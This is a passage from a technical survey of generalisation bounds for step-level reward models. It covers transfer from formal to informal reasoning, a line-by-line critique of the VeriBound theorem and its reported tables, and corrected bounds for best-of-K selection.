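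### From formal proofs to ordinary reasoning

Measured transfer is much better than these bounds guarantee. Kamoi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on their 40,000 formal steps, half from logic problems checked by Z3 and half from proofs checked by Isabelle. They tested the models on ordinary written reasoning, whose total variation distance from the training steps must be close to 1.

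The most direct test used the human step labels in ProcessBench. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 50% is chance. In the other tests, the reward model chose the best of seven solutions, scoring each by its lowest-scoring step. "Before" refers to the same language model used as a reward model without the extra training.

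| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in ProcessBench (AUROC) | 67.4% | 77.3% | 75.9% | 85.8% |
| Logic, best of seven | 48.9% | 50.6% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics, best of seven | 53.0% | 54.7% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8% | 55.6% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| General knowledge without mathematics | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
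| Three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard | 74.0% | 80.0% | 69.7% | 70.7% |

The ProcessBench results are strong evidence of transfer from formal to informal mathematics. Both models gained about ten points on average, and at least seven even on olympiad problems. On the last three rows, which are furthest from the training tasks, Llama made statistically significant gains on two, but none of Qwen's gains was significant.

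These results are consistent with the total variation bound, which is an upper limit and allows any error rate when the distance is near 1. They also do not yield a certificate. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUROC and still reject too many steps at a threshold of ½, as the rounding example suggests it might.

The similarity between training and test data still mattered. Llama trained on logic alone scored 46.0% on LogicNLI, an informal logic benchmark, compared with 41.2% when trained on both logic and Isabelle proofs. Trained on Isabelle proofs alone, it scored 90.4% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 88.4% when trained on both. On three less closely related benchmarks, training on both was best. Training on 10,000 steps worked about as well as training on all 40,000, as one would expect if the remaining error came mostly from the distribution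 shift rather than the sample size.

Training a reward model on mathematics can also make it worse at other tasks. Kamoi and colleagues tested three existing Qwen-based reward models, two trained on mathematics and one on both mathematics and code. All three did worse on average than Qwen 2.5 7B without this training, both at judging whether one sentence follows from another and on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On questions that list past events and ask in which time slot a person was free, the model trained on PRM800K scored 82.0% and the untrained model scored 91.2%.

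It is less clear why formal training helps with informal steps. Kamoi and colleagues point out that a reward model outputs one of the same two verdicts in either setting, so training on symbols changes its behaviour less than training it to write symbolic proofs would. The models could also judge informal steps fairly well before formal training, so the training may have improved an existing ability. In the discrepancy bound, μ is probably small because one classifier can do well on both kinds of step, but no bound gives a useful number from this here.

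### From mathematics to code

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compares two reward models built on Qwen2.5-72B. One was trained on mathematical solutions from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, after a filter had removed steps on which several language models disagreed about the error. The other was trained on programming problems, with solutions and labels written by language models. Each reward model then chose among programs sampled from three language models on four programming benchmarks. The table averages the four pass rates.

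| Model writing the programs | No selection | Majority vote | Mathematics reward model | Code reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics model did better in eight of the twelve comparisons and the code model in two, with two ties. Chen and colleagues conclude that reward models generalise well from mathematics to code. The mathematics model clearly helps, but the comparison with the code model is less informative because the two training sets differ in label quality as well as subject. Cleaner mathematical labels may have offset a real loss from the change of subject.

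The benchmarks also measure whether the chosen program works, not whether the reward model judged its steps correctly. Chen and colleagues compared the patterns of weight activation that different responses produce in a language model. The patterns were more similar between the mathematical and programming responses that the reward model selected than between unselected ones (similarity scores of 30.95 and 26.75). They also found that the reward model gave higher scores to responses in which the generating model reconsiders an earlier step. Some of what transfers may therefore be a preference for a style of reasoning that often accompanies correct answers. That preference would be less reliable with a generating model that uses the style whether or not its steps are correct.

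## A bound that uses both measures: VeriBound checked line by line

In June 2026, Rahman and Alsharari posted a theorem meant to explain why reward models trained on formally verified steps also improve on informal reasoning. It bounds the test error by the sum of the training error, terms for label noise and distribution shift, a KL term and a Rademacher term. The KL and Rademacher terms both measure how freely training could choose the classifier, and either would be enough.

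### A limit on the KL divergence defines a class

Fix a prior P and a number k, and consider every posterior Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ k. Each of these posteriors gives one function of a labelled step z, its average loss:

ℓ_Q(z) = E_{h∼Q} loss(h, z).

The functions form a class, so they have a Rademacher complexity. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari proved in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction* (2008) that this complexity is at most √(2k/n) for losses between 0 and 1.

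The change of measure from the PAC-Bayes proof gives the same result. For given random signs ε_i and any λ > 0, it says that every Q in the class satisfies

(λ/n) Σ ε_i ℓ_Q(z_i) ≤ k + ln E_{h∼P} exp( (λ/n) Σ ε_i loss(h, z_i) ).

The right-hand side does not depend on Q, so it also bounds the supremum over Q. We then average both sides over the signs. By Jensen's inequality, moving the average inside the logarithm can only increase the right-hand side. For a fixed h, the exponential is a product of n factors, one per step, and each factor averages at most exp(λ²/(2n²)), because (e^a + e^(−a))/2 ≤ e^(a²/2). The product therefore averages at most exp(λ²/(2n)), and dividing by λ bounds the complexity by k/λ + λ/(2n). This bound is smallest at λ = √(2kn), where it equals √(2k/n).

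Massart's lemma is a special case. With a uniform prior over M classifiers, a point mass on any of them has a divergence of ln M, and the formula becomes √(2 ln M/n).

Kakade and colleagues derived the result from a more general theorem about linear functions. The average loss ℓ_Q(z) is linear in Q, with the posterior as a weight vector that has one entry per classifier, and the classifiers' losses on a step as that step's features. The theorem applies whenever a strongly convex function (one that curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola) limits the weight vectors. It gives the linear head's BR/√n when that function is the squared length, and √(2k/n) when it is the KL divergence.

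In the running example, with k = 50 and n = 10,000, the complexity is at most 0.1. The Rademacher theorem then gives

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + 2√(2k/n) + √( ln(1/δ)/(2n) ),

which is 31.2% for a training error of 10%. The square-root PAC-Bayes bound was 15.4%. Some of the difference is easy to recover. Subtracting ½ from every loss does not change the average over random signs, but it halves the largest absolute value and hence the complexity, which brings the ceiling down to 21.2%. The factor of two that remains comes from the ghost sample.

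This version also requires the developer to fix k in advance. In an appendix to a draft of their paper, Kakade and colleagues remove the requirement by splitting the possible divergences into ranges that end at 4, 8, 16 and so on, and giving each range a share of δ. The result holds for every posterior:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + 4.5 √( max(KL(Q‖P), 2)/n ) + √( ln(1/δ)/(2n) ).

For the running example, this gives 43.0%. Kakade and colleagues point out that their bound, unlike McAllester's original theorem, has no ln n term and is therefore sharper for a fixed posterior and a large enough sample. With δ = 0.05, however, their bound would need more than 10^90 examples to beat the square-root form. They say proving the PAC-Bayes theorem was not their goal and that they made little attempt to optimise the constants.

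### Why one term is enough

An average over classifiers cannot match the random signs better than the best single classifier, so the complexity of the class of posteriors is at most Rad_n(G), the complexity of the whole loss class, however large k is. The Rademacher term for the whole class therefore already covers the part that a limit on the KL divergence picks out.

The reverse does not hold, because a class can have small complexity while its posteriors have large divergences. Thresholds on a line produce only n + 1 patterns of verdicts on n steps. For 10,000 steps, Massart's lemma bounds their complexity by 0.043, which limits the generalisation gap to 0.055 with 95% confidence. But Livni and Moran's theorem shows that the divergence for the same class can be arbitrarily large. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) treats this as a deficiency of standard PAC-Bayes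 bounds. *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* (2017) derives both kinds of bound from one complexity measure, and mentions that standard PAC-Bayes bounds on the excess risk shrink at the wrong rate for very large classes.

A developer who doesn't know which bound will be lower can compute each with δ/2 and report the lower one. Adding the two terms is also valid, since neither is negative, but the sum is looser than either bound alone.

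The loss can be large, as the linear head with Gaussian noise shows. With a noise level of 1, its average training error was at most 13.6% and its divergence was 50, so the square-root form gives an upper bound of 19.0%. The Gaussian posterior spreads over weight vectors of every length, so the hypothesis class must contain them all. Suppose the head has 4,096 features. For any labels on 4,096 steps with linearly independent features, some weight vector fits them. It can therefore match the random signs on those steps while doing no worse than chance, on average, on the other 5,904. Twice the Rademacher complexity of the scores is then at least 0.41, and adding this to the 19.0% gives at least 60%.

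### The theorem and its plan of proof

In the notation used so far, Theorem 12 of Rahman and Alsharari states that, for a loss between 0 and 1 and a prior independent of the training data, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R′(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + η + TV + 2·TV·Lip_Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√n/δ))/(2n) ) + 2 Rad_n(H)

for every posterior Q. Here R̂(Q) is the average training error against the labels from the formal verifier, η is the share of those labels that are wrong, and TV is the total variation distance between training and test steps. Lip_Q is the average Lipschitz constant of classifiers drawn from Q, that is, the most that a classifier's score can change per unit of change in its input. (Rahman and Alsharari write Δ_fv for η and D_α for TV.)

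The plan of the proof is sound. It goes from the training error to the expected error on formal tasks with the verifier's labels, then to the error with true labels, and then to the error on the test tasks. Each stage has its own lemma, and most of the mistakes are in the lemmas.

### From the verifier's labels to the true labels

Rahman and Alsharari call η the "formal verification accuracy", and their introduction describes it as the probability that the verifier produces the correct label, but their formal definition makes it the probability of a wrong label. The formal definition is the correct one for the theorem, because a verifier that is right 98% of the time should add 0.02 to the bound, not 0.98. Their tables also treat η as an error rate, so the name is confusing but harmless.

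Lemma 9 states that the error against the verifier's labels (the noisy error) equals the true error plus η. The proof shows only that the two differ by at most η, which is the additive rule for wrong labels. The equality would allow subtracting η from an upper bound on the noisy error to bound the true error, but this is valid only if the classifier never agrees with a wrong label. Theorem 12 adds η instead, which requires only the inequality, so the misstatement does not affect the theorem.

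The theorem also assumes that the verifier's label changes gradually with the representation of the step. A label that is either 0 or 1 can't do this unless every correct step is some minimum distance from every incorrect one. In the earlier logic example, replacing "if A then B" with "if B then C" was enough to make an incorrect step correct. The proof never uses this assumption, so the theorem holds without it.

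### From formal tasks to test tasks

Lemma 10 bounds the change in error between formal tasks and test tasks by TV + 2·TV·Lip(h), where Lip(h) is the Lipschitz constant of the classifier. The Lipschitz term is unnecessary, because halfway through the proof the bound is TV times the largest possible loss, which is at most TV since the loss is at most 1. The extra term can also make the bound much looser. For a linear head with a weight vector of length 10 followed by a sigmoid, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the features can be as high as 2.5. A TV distance of 0.05 then adds 0.30 to the bound instead of 0.05. For a whole language model, the constant is undefined until someone chooses how to measure distances between texts.

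The definition of the distance is a more serious problem. Rahman and Alsharari define TV over reasoning steps alone, without the problem, the earlier steps or the label, even though their true label, y*(s, T), depends on the task T as well as the step s. For example, the step "B holds, therefore C" is correct in a problem that lists "if B then C" among its premises and wrong in a problem from which C does not follow. If all training problems are of the first kind and all test problems are of the second, the steps can still have the same distribution, so TV is zero. A classifier that always accepts this step would then be right about it on every training problem and wrong on every test problem, so Lemma 10 is false as stated.

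Measuring the distance between the joint distributions of complete input and true label, as in the previous section, makes the lemma true but the distance much larger. Half of the steps in Kamoi and colleagues' training set are wrong. Their evaluation on ProcessBench uses each solution only up to its first error, so each contains at most one wrong step. If one test step in ten is wrong, the difference in labels alone makes the joint distance at least 0.4. The difference between formal notation and ordinary prose brings it close to 1.

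### From the sample to the distribution

Lemma 11 bounds the difference between training error and expected error by √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + 2 Rad_n(H), but it states this for a single classifier h. If h is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality is enough, without the Rademacher term. When training chooses h, the bound has to hold for every classifier in the class simultaneously. Rahman and Alsharari apply McDiarmid's inequality to the training error of one classifier, whereas the standard proof applies it to the largest gap between training and expected error across the class.

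The lemma also uses the complexity of the scores where it needs the complexity of the losses. This makes no difference if the loss is the absolute difference between score and label. It matters for verdicts, because a class whose scores all lie within 0.001 of the threshold has a tiny complexity, but its verdicts could still fit every possible labelling.

The standard theorem would repair Lemma 11, but deleting the lemma is simpler. The next line of the proof applies the PAC-Bayes theorem, which bounds the same gap by itself. Lemma 11 adds only the Rademacher term and a slightly larger logarithm, ln(4√n/δ) instead of ln(2√n/δ).

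Finally, the theorem takes n to be the total number of labelled steps, but these steps are not all independent because the formal training set contains several from the same solution. As before, n should be the number of independent solutions or problems, so the theorem's KL term is too small. If 40,000 steps came from 5,000 independent solutions, correcting n would raise the KL term for a divergence of 50 from 2.7 percentage points to 7.6.

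### What remains true

With these repairs, the theorem reads

R′(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + η + TV(D, D′) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n) ),

where n counts independent solutions and TV(D, D′) is the distance between joint distributions. If 2% of labels in the running example are wrong and the distance is 0.05, the ceiling is 22.4%, or 20.5% with the binary-KL form in place of the last term.

Every part of this statement was known before 2026. Rahman and Alsharari deserve credit for combining noise, shift and sampling error in one inequality for step-level reward models. Their argument for formal verification also has some merit, since cutting the label error rate from 12% to 2% lowers the sum by ten percentage points if nothing else changes.

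The paper's purpose was to explain why formal training helps with informal reasoning, but the inequality does not explain this because it is vacuous when the distance is close to 1. Rahman and Alsharari conclude that transfer depends on label noise and distribution shift. The theorem shows only that low noise and a small shift, together with a low training error and a small divergence, are sufficient for transfer. A small shift is not necessary, because a classifier can transfer perfectly between two sources that have no step in common.

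### Sample size and convergence

Rahman and Alsharari also ask how many labelled steps it takes for the test error to exceed the training error by at most ε. They give different answers in different places:

- the abstract has O( d ln(d/δ)/ε² ), where d is the complexity of the hypothesis class;
- Theorem 13 has C( KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√n/δ) ) / (ε − η − TV − 2·TV·Lip_Q)², where C is a constant;
- the appendix has the same numerator as Theorem 13, but with ε² as the denominator.

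The differences are large. With ε = 0.10, η = 0.02, TV = 0.05, a divergence of 50, δ = 0.05, no Lipschitz term, and C = ½ (its value without a Rademacher term), Theorem 13 requires about 33,000 steps and the appendix about 2,900. If ε is 0.07 or less, no number of steps is enough under Theorem 13, while the other two formulas still give a finite number.

Theorem 13 is right about this, because more labels from the same verifier on the same formal tasks would not remove the noise or the shift. The formula in the abstract does not follow from the theorem, since d does not appear in the proofs. If d were the number of weights in a model with eight billion weights, ε = 0.10 would require about 20 trillion steps, ignoring constant factors.

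Theorem 13 has a separate flaw. Its proof absorbs the Rademacher term into C on the grounds that the term shrinks like 1/√n. This holds for linear heads with bounded weight norm, but the term stays near its maximum for networks that can fit any labels on the sample, so no single constant C works for every class. Deleting the Rademacher term also fixes this flaw.

The appendix also claims that the KL divergence of any posterior is at most nη²/(2σ²) plus a logarithmic term, where σ² is the variance of the verifier. This cannot be right, because a point mass under a continuous prior has infinite divergence regardless of label quality. The claim would also undermine the sample-size result that the appendix derives from it, because a divergence that grows in proportion to n contributes up to η/(2σ) to the bound, and more data would not reduce this contribution. The proof of Theorem 12 in the main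 text does not use the claim, so the theorem is unaffected.

A separate theorem concerns the speed of training. It assumes only that the loss is smooth and the gradients have limited variance, and it concludes that the training loss approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of about (ln T)/T after T steps. Neural network losses can have several valleys. Gradient descent without noise that starts at the bottom of a shallow valley stays there, although it meets both assumptions. The conclusion needs a further condition, such as convexity, but it has no bearing on the generalisation bound. (Rahman and Alsharari also bound the error of best-of-K selection, a subject for the next section.)

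### The values that the experiments would need

Rahman and Alsharari trained Llama-3-8B on formally verified steps using stochastic gradient descent. They report that it judged 78.6% of ProcessBench steps correctly, compared with 77.9% for the earlier model from Kamoi and colleagues. The theoretical upper bound on the error was 23.7%, which is 2.3 percentage points above the measured error of 21.4%. They describe the bound as tight to within a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 across all their tests.

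Computing such a ceiling from Theorem 12 requires a prior, a posterior, their KL divergence, the Rademacher complexity, the Lipschitz constants and the distance between the training and test distributions. The paper gives a numerical value only for the distance, and does not explain how that was measured.

The lowest bound in the paper is 0.152, for a verifier that makes no mistakes. Even if the training error, the shift and the Rademacher term were all zero, the KL term could be no larger than 0.152. With 40,000 independent steps and δ = 0.05, that limits the divergence to about 1,840 nats, or some 2,650 bits of description. Lamb and colleagues needed specially designed adapters to get below that figure, and Rahman and Alsharari mention no compression of this kind.

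The Rademacher term is even harder to reconcile with the reported bounds. If a class of scores can match every pattern of labels on the sample, its complexity is ½, so the term 2 Rad_n(H) equals 1 and makes the bound vacuous by itself. The random-label experiments with image classifiers suggest that an unrestricted eight-billion-weight network would come close to this complexity.

*Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a blog post about the Qwen3.5-4B certificates described earlier, makes a narrower claim that covers only fresh data from the training distribution.

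### The tables against the theorem

The clearest conflict is in the distribution-shift results. The theorem adds the full distance TV to other terms that are all nonnegative, so the bound can never be smaller than TV. Rahman and Alsharari report the following values.

| Distance TV | Reported bound | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.168 | 0.082 |
| 0.10 | 0.184 | 0.085 |
| 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.089 |
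| 0.20 | 0.218 | 0.094 |
| 0.25 | 0.235 | 0.098 |
| 0.30 | 0.252 | 0.103 |

In the last two rows, the reported bound is below the distance itself, so no choice of prior, posterior or training error could produce those values from Theorem 12. Raising the distance from 0.05 to 0.30 should also raise the bound by at least 0.25 if the training data stay the same, but the reported increase is 0.084.

The experiments also use a weight α on the shift term and a weight β on the Lipschitz term, with the best results at α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. Theorem 12 contains neither weight, and its proof does not allow a weight below 1. Even with α = 0.5, the shift term would add 0.125 between the first row and the last, which is more than the table shows.

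The conflict is milder for label noise. Raising η from 0 to 0.20 raises the reported bound by 0.168 instead of 0.20. This is consistent with the theorem if the training error or another term fell by 0.032 at the same time, but training error normally rises when it is measured against noisier labels.

Rahman and Alsharari also removed terms from the bound one at a time and reported the gap, in percentage points, between the bound and the measured error. The measured accuracy was 78.6% throughout.

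| Version of the bound | Reported gap |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2.3 |
| Without the label-noise term | 4.1 |
| Without the shift term | 3.7 |
| Without the Lipschitz term | 3.2 |
| Without the Rademacher term | 2.9 |

Removing a term that cannot be negative lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged, so the gap should never widen. Perhaps the gap is an absolute difference, and the shortened bounds fell below the measured error. The label-noise term would then be 2.3 + 4.1 = 6.4 points, and the other three 6.0, 5.5 and 5.2. The four terms would total 23.1 of the 23.7 points in the complete bound, leaving about 0.6 for the training error and the KL term. That is too little, because with 40,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the KL term is at least 1.1 points even when the divergence is zero. The pattern would make more sense if "without" meant replacing a measured quantity with a cruder upper limit, but the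 paper describes no such replacement.

The reported tightness also varies within the paper. On the MATH portion of ProcessBench, the ceiling is 20.2% and the measured error is 17.9%, a ratio of 1.13. Elsewhere, the paper gives a ratio of 1.5 for MATH and calls it the tightest of the six benchmarks.

The ceilings follow the measured errors surprisingly closely. Measured error ranges from 14.4% to 28.0% across the four parts of ProcessBench, and the ceiling is 2.2 to 2.5 points higher on each. The training error, label noise, KL and Rademacher terms depend only on training, so they are the same for all four parts. The total variation distance would therefore have to account for nearly all the variation in measured error, but it measures how different the steps are, not how hard they are to judge.

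As further support, Rahman and Alsharari report that the measured generalisation error fell like n^(−0.49) as the training set grew, compared with a predicted n^(−0.50). The predicted rate describes only the sampling terms. With η = 0.02 and TV = 0.05, the allowance in the corrected theorem falls from 0.124 to 0.097 as n goes from 10,000 to 40,000, which corresponds to n^(−0.18). Most sampling arguments also give an exponent near −½, so the measured rate provides little support for this particular theorem.

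These discrepancies concern the reported bounds and do not show that the measured accuracies are wrong. Rahman and Alsharari say they average over five random seeds and report standard deviations, but their tables don't include them, so it is hard to tell whether the 0.7-point advantage over the earlier model is more than chance. There appears to be no revised version or published reply as of October 2026. For others to check the bounds, Rahman and Alsharari would need to publish the prior, the posterior, the training error, the divergence and the method for measuring the distance.

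## From errors on steps to choosing a whole solution

The bounds so far limit how often a reward model misjudges a single step. Developers mostly use these models to choose between whole solutions, so they care how often the chosen solution is wrong. Deriving a bound on that error rate from the step-level bounds takes a further argument. Two of the papers already discussed offer one, but neither works as it stands.

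### How step errors add up

Let ε be the step error, the probability that the model misjudges a randomly drawn step of a new solution, and suppose every solution has T steps. A solution then contains Tε misjudged steps on average. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it contains at least one is at most Tε.

| Ceiling on step error | Ceiling for 10 steps | Ceiling for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
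| 13.5% | vacuous | vacuous |
| 1% | 10% | vacuous |
| 0.58% | 5.8% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The 13.5% in the top row is the ceiling from the running example, which becomes vacuous at eight steps. The 0.58% is the ceiling for the same KL divergence of 50 when the model makes no mistakes on its 10,000 training steps. Lowering the ceiling to 0.1% at that divergence would take about 59,000 independent examples, also with no training mistakes.

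The factor T is unavoidable if we know only the step error, because the misjudged steps could all fall in different solutions. If they cluster in the same solutions, the probability that a solution contains a misjudged step can be as low as ε. With independent mistakes and a step error of 1%, this probability is 9.6% for 10 steps and 63% for 100.

A developer who has labels for every step can avoid the factor T by treating each solution as one example, with a loss of 1 if the model misjudges any of its steps. The earlier theorems then apply directly, with n as the number of solutions. Suppose the model misjudges at least one of the ten steps in 30% of 10,000 training solutions. With a divergence of 50, the binary-KL upper bound on this rate for new solutions is 35.1%.

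### A counterexample to VeriBound's best-of-K theorem

Rahman and Alsharari bound the probability that best-of-K selection returns a wrong answer. If each solution is correct with probability p, their Theorem 15 gives

error ≤ (1 − p)^K + Kε(1 − p)^(K−1) + ½K(K − 1)ε².

The term (1 − p)^K is the probability that all K solutions are wrong, in which case no selection rule can help. The other two terms are meant to cover the case where the reward model picks a wrong solution even though a correct one is available.

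Suppose every solution has 100 steps. Half of the solutions are entirely correct, and the other half each contain one bad step that makes the answer wrong. A reward model that gives every step the same passing score is wrong only on the bad steps, so ε is ½ × 1/100, or 0.005. For K = 5, the formula gives an error of at most 0.033. But all five solutions have the same score, so the choice among them is random and wrong half the time.

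Selection can also fail without ties. If the model scores bad steps at 0.99 and all others at 0.90, it still approves every step and the step error is still 0.005. But a wrong solution now gets the highest total score whenever at least one of the five is wrong, so the error in choosing a solution rises to 97%.

The proof uses ε as if it were the probability of misjudging a whole solution, which leaves out the factor T. Restoring that factor would not fix the formula, because it also fails for solutions with a single step. Suppose half of these are right, and the model approves all the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. The step error is again 0.005. An approved solution is wrong with probability 0.005/0.505, or about 1%, so for K = 11, picking at random among the approved solutions gives an error of about 1%, while the formula gives 0.2%. The proof multiplies the model's error by (1 − p)^(K−1),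 the probability that K − 1 solutions are all wrong, but the model can also pick a wrong solution when several are right.

According to a corollary, the error is smallest at K = 1/ε, rounded up, but this does not follow from the formula. With ε = 0.005 and p = ½, the formula's value is smallest at K = 11 and has risen to about 0.50 at K = 200, the corollary's optimum.

The selection rule also has the wrong sign. Rahman and Alsharari code incorrect steps as 1, yet their rule keeps the solution with the highest total score. With a perfect reward model, it would therefore select the solution with the most errors. They presumably meant the lowest total. The sign doesn't affect the counterexample with equal scores.

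They report theoretical limits for best-of-5 accuracy that are 1.8 to 2.4 points below the measured accuracy on five benchmarks, but do not give the values of p and ε used to calculate them. A false formula could also produce limits below the measured accuracy, so this agreement is little evidence for the theorem.

A correct version is easy to prove if solutions with only correct steps have correct answers. Let the developer score each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so that a solution with every step approved beats any solution with a rejected step. If the K solutions include a fully correct one and the model misjudges no step in any of them, the choice is right. Hence

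error ≤ (1 − p)^K + KTε,

where p is the probability of a fully correct solution and is the same for every problem. For K = 5, T = 10 and p = ½, a step error of 0.2% gives a ceiling of 13.1%. With a step error of 2% the bound is vacuous.

### The premises of Song and colleagues' theorem

Song and colleagues compare scores instead of counting wrong verdicts. For a fixed problem, each of K independently sampled solutions has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a score from the reward model. Let γ be the gap in true reward between the best solution and the runner-up. Their Theorem 4.5 has four premises:

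- **Rewards track answers.** Any solution with a true reward of at least some threshold τ has the correct answer.
- **Coverage.** The probability p_K that at least one of the K solutions reaches τ approaches 1 as K grows.
- **Accuracy on every candidate.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the score of every one of the K solutions is within Δ of its true reward.
- **Random errors.** Given the solutions, the differences between score and true reward are independent, average to zero and never exceed Δ in size.

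The probability of a correct answer is then at least

p_K [ 1 − δ − (K − 1) exp(−γ²/(8Δ²)) ].

Coverage is a strong assumption because a language model may have no chance of solving some problems. The inequality does not need this assumption because p_K appears in the result.

The theorem assumes accuracy on every candidate, which PAC-Bayes does not establish. Song and colleagues set Δ equal to their upper bound on the generalisation gap. That bound leaves out the training error, and because it applies to an average over all solutions, it guarantees little about any one of them. For example, an average error of 0.1 is compatible with perfect scores on 90% of solutions and completely wrong scores, each with an error of 1, on the other 10%.

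The premise about random errors is even harder to satisfy. Once the reward model and the solutions are fixed, the errors are fixed numbers, so each has mean zero only if it is zero. Drawing the model from a posterior would make the errors random, but the same draw scores all K solutions, so there is no reason for the errors to be independent. If the true reward is either 0 or 1, scores between 0 and 1 can only be too low for correct solutions and too high for wrong ones, so a solution's error cannot have mean zero unless its score is always exact.

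The theorem hardly uses this premise. For three or more candidates, the bound is positive only if γ is more than about 2.35Δ. But once γ exceeds 2Δ, accurate scores on every candidate are enough to rank the best solution first, without any probability calculation, because its score is above its true reward minus Δ and each rival's score is below that rival's true reward plus Δ.

Another problem is that the bound is vacuous when two solutions tie for the highest true reward, because the gap γ is then zero, even though a second correct solution makes a correct choice easier. With true rewards of 0 and 1 and p = ½, only 16% of samples of five solutions contain exactly one correct solution. Drawing more solutions makes ties more likely. The natural correction is to measure the gap between the best correct solution and the best incorrect one.

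Song and colleagues also derive a condition on p_K for reaching a target accuracy and conclude that a less accurate reward model needs more samples. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its right-hand side increases with K.

Their measurements show that step error and selection can be only loosely related. They tested five reward models on labelled steps from PRM800K, then used each to guide searches by the same language model, Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, with their search controller. MATH-500 and AIME24 are sets of competition problems.

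| Reward model | Cross-entropy on test steps | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 2.78 | 83.6% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 3.47 | 86.3% | 24.1% |
| RLHFlow Mistral 8B | 3.87 | 84.1% | 21.1% |
| RLHFlow DeepSeek 8B | 3.87 | 83.6% | 22.3% |
| Skywork 1.5B | 4.43 | 86.0% | 23.6% |

The model with the lowest test error did worst on AIME24, and the one with the highest test error came second on both benchmarks. However, all five had a cross-entropy above 0.69, which is what a model would get by scoring every step ½, so the test may mainly reflect overconfident scores or differences in what counts as a good step.

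### A repair with Markov's inequality

A bound on the average error also limits how often large errors occur. Suppose a certificate bounds the average absolute difference between a solution's score and its true reward by m. By Markov's inequality, the difference is at least t with probability at most m/t, for any t > 0. By a union bound, the probability that this happens for at least one of K solutions is at most Km/t.

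If correct solutions have a true reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, errors below ½ cannot change their order. Setting t = ½ gives

P(correct answer) ≥ p_K − 2Km.

For p = ½ and K = 5, p_K is 96.9%. An average error of 0.01 guarantees an accuracy of at least 86.9%, but an average error of 0.135 gives no guarantee of accuracy.

The factor of two is easy to remove. When a wrong solution scores at least as high as a correct one, their errors add up to at least 1. The errors of all K solutions add up to at most Km on average, so the probability of such a misranking is at most Km. The guarantee rises to 91.9% for m = 0.01 and to 29.4% for m = 0.135. Neither version assumes anything about the sign or independence of the errors.

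The repaired result holds on average over problems, whereas Song and colleagues state theirs for one fixed problem. A certificate on the average cannot rule out very poor scores on a few problems. At most one problem in ten can have an average error of 10m or more, but the certificate doesn't identify which ones. The error m also measures mistakes on whole solutions, not steps. If the developer has only a step certificate and rejects any solution with a rejected step, the corresponding ceiling is Tε, which reintroduces the factor KT.

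### How selection changes the distribution

The factor K from the union bound also limits how far selection can shift the distribution of solutions. Let A be any set of solutions, such as the wrong solutions that the model approves. The selected solution is in A only if at least one of the K candidates is, and the probability of that is at most K times the probability that a single candidate is in A. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of any solution by at most K, so the average loss on selected solutions is at most K times the average before selection.

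The factor is close to exact when the model overrates a rare kind of wrong solution. If 1% of solutions are of this kind and the model always ranks them first, they make up 4.9% of the outputs for K = 5 and 47% for K = 64. Correct solutions that the model underrates become rarer after selection. A certificate for the overall error does not distinguish these two kinds of mistake, so the developer has to allow for the worse case.

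When the original error is small, multiplying it by K gives a much tighter upper bound than adding the total variation distance. For K = 5, that distance is about 0.53 for any reward model that gives no two solutions the same score. If the original error is 1%, multiplying by K gives a bound of 5%, while adding the distance gives 54%.

Selection during a search can change the distribution far more. Suppose the search samples K continuations at every step and keeps the one with the highest score. Each step can then be up to K times as probable as without selection, and a solution of T steps up to K^T times as probable, which is about a million times for K = 4 and T = 10.

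For best-of-K with a fixed language model and a fixed K, the developer can bound selection errors more directly by treating each problem and its K sampled solutions as one example, with a loss of 1 if the reward model selects a wrong answer. This loss depends only on the classifier and the example, so the PAC-Bayes theorem applies without a factor of K or T. If selection fails on 10% of 10,000 training problems and the divergence is 50, the upper bound on the failure rate for new problems is 13.5%. With 2,000 held-out problems, Hoeffding's inequality adds 2.7 percentage points to the measured failure rate. Both methods require only known final answers, but their bounds don't cover individual steps, other language models or other values of K.

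### Learning to find the first faulty step

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of verifiers' errors on whole solutions. Its verifier reads a problem and a partial solution and judges the last step. Running it on each step in turn either approves the whole solution or locates the first faulty step. The verifier errs on a solution if it disagrees with a perfect verifier on any step up to and including the first faulty one. Later steps don't count, which suits datasets such as PRM800K, where labelling usually stops at the first error.

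The simplest version assumes independent solutions from one distribution, correct labels for the first faulty step, and a class H that contains the perfect verifier. This last assumption is known as *realisability*. For a class of M verifiers, let ε now stand for the permitted error per solution. Any verifier that agrees with all the training labels has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training solutions is at least

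(1/ε) ( ln M + ln(1/δ) ).

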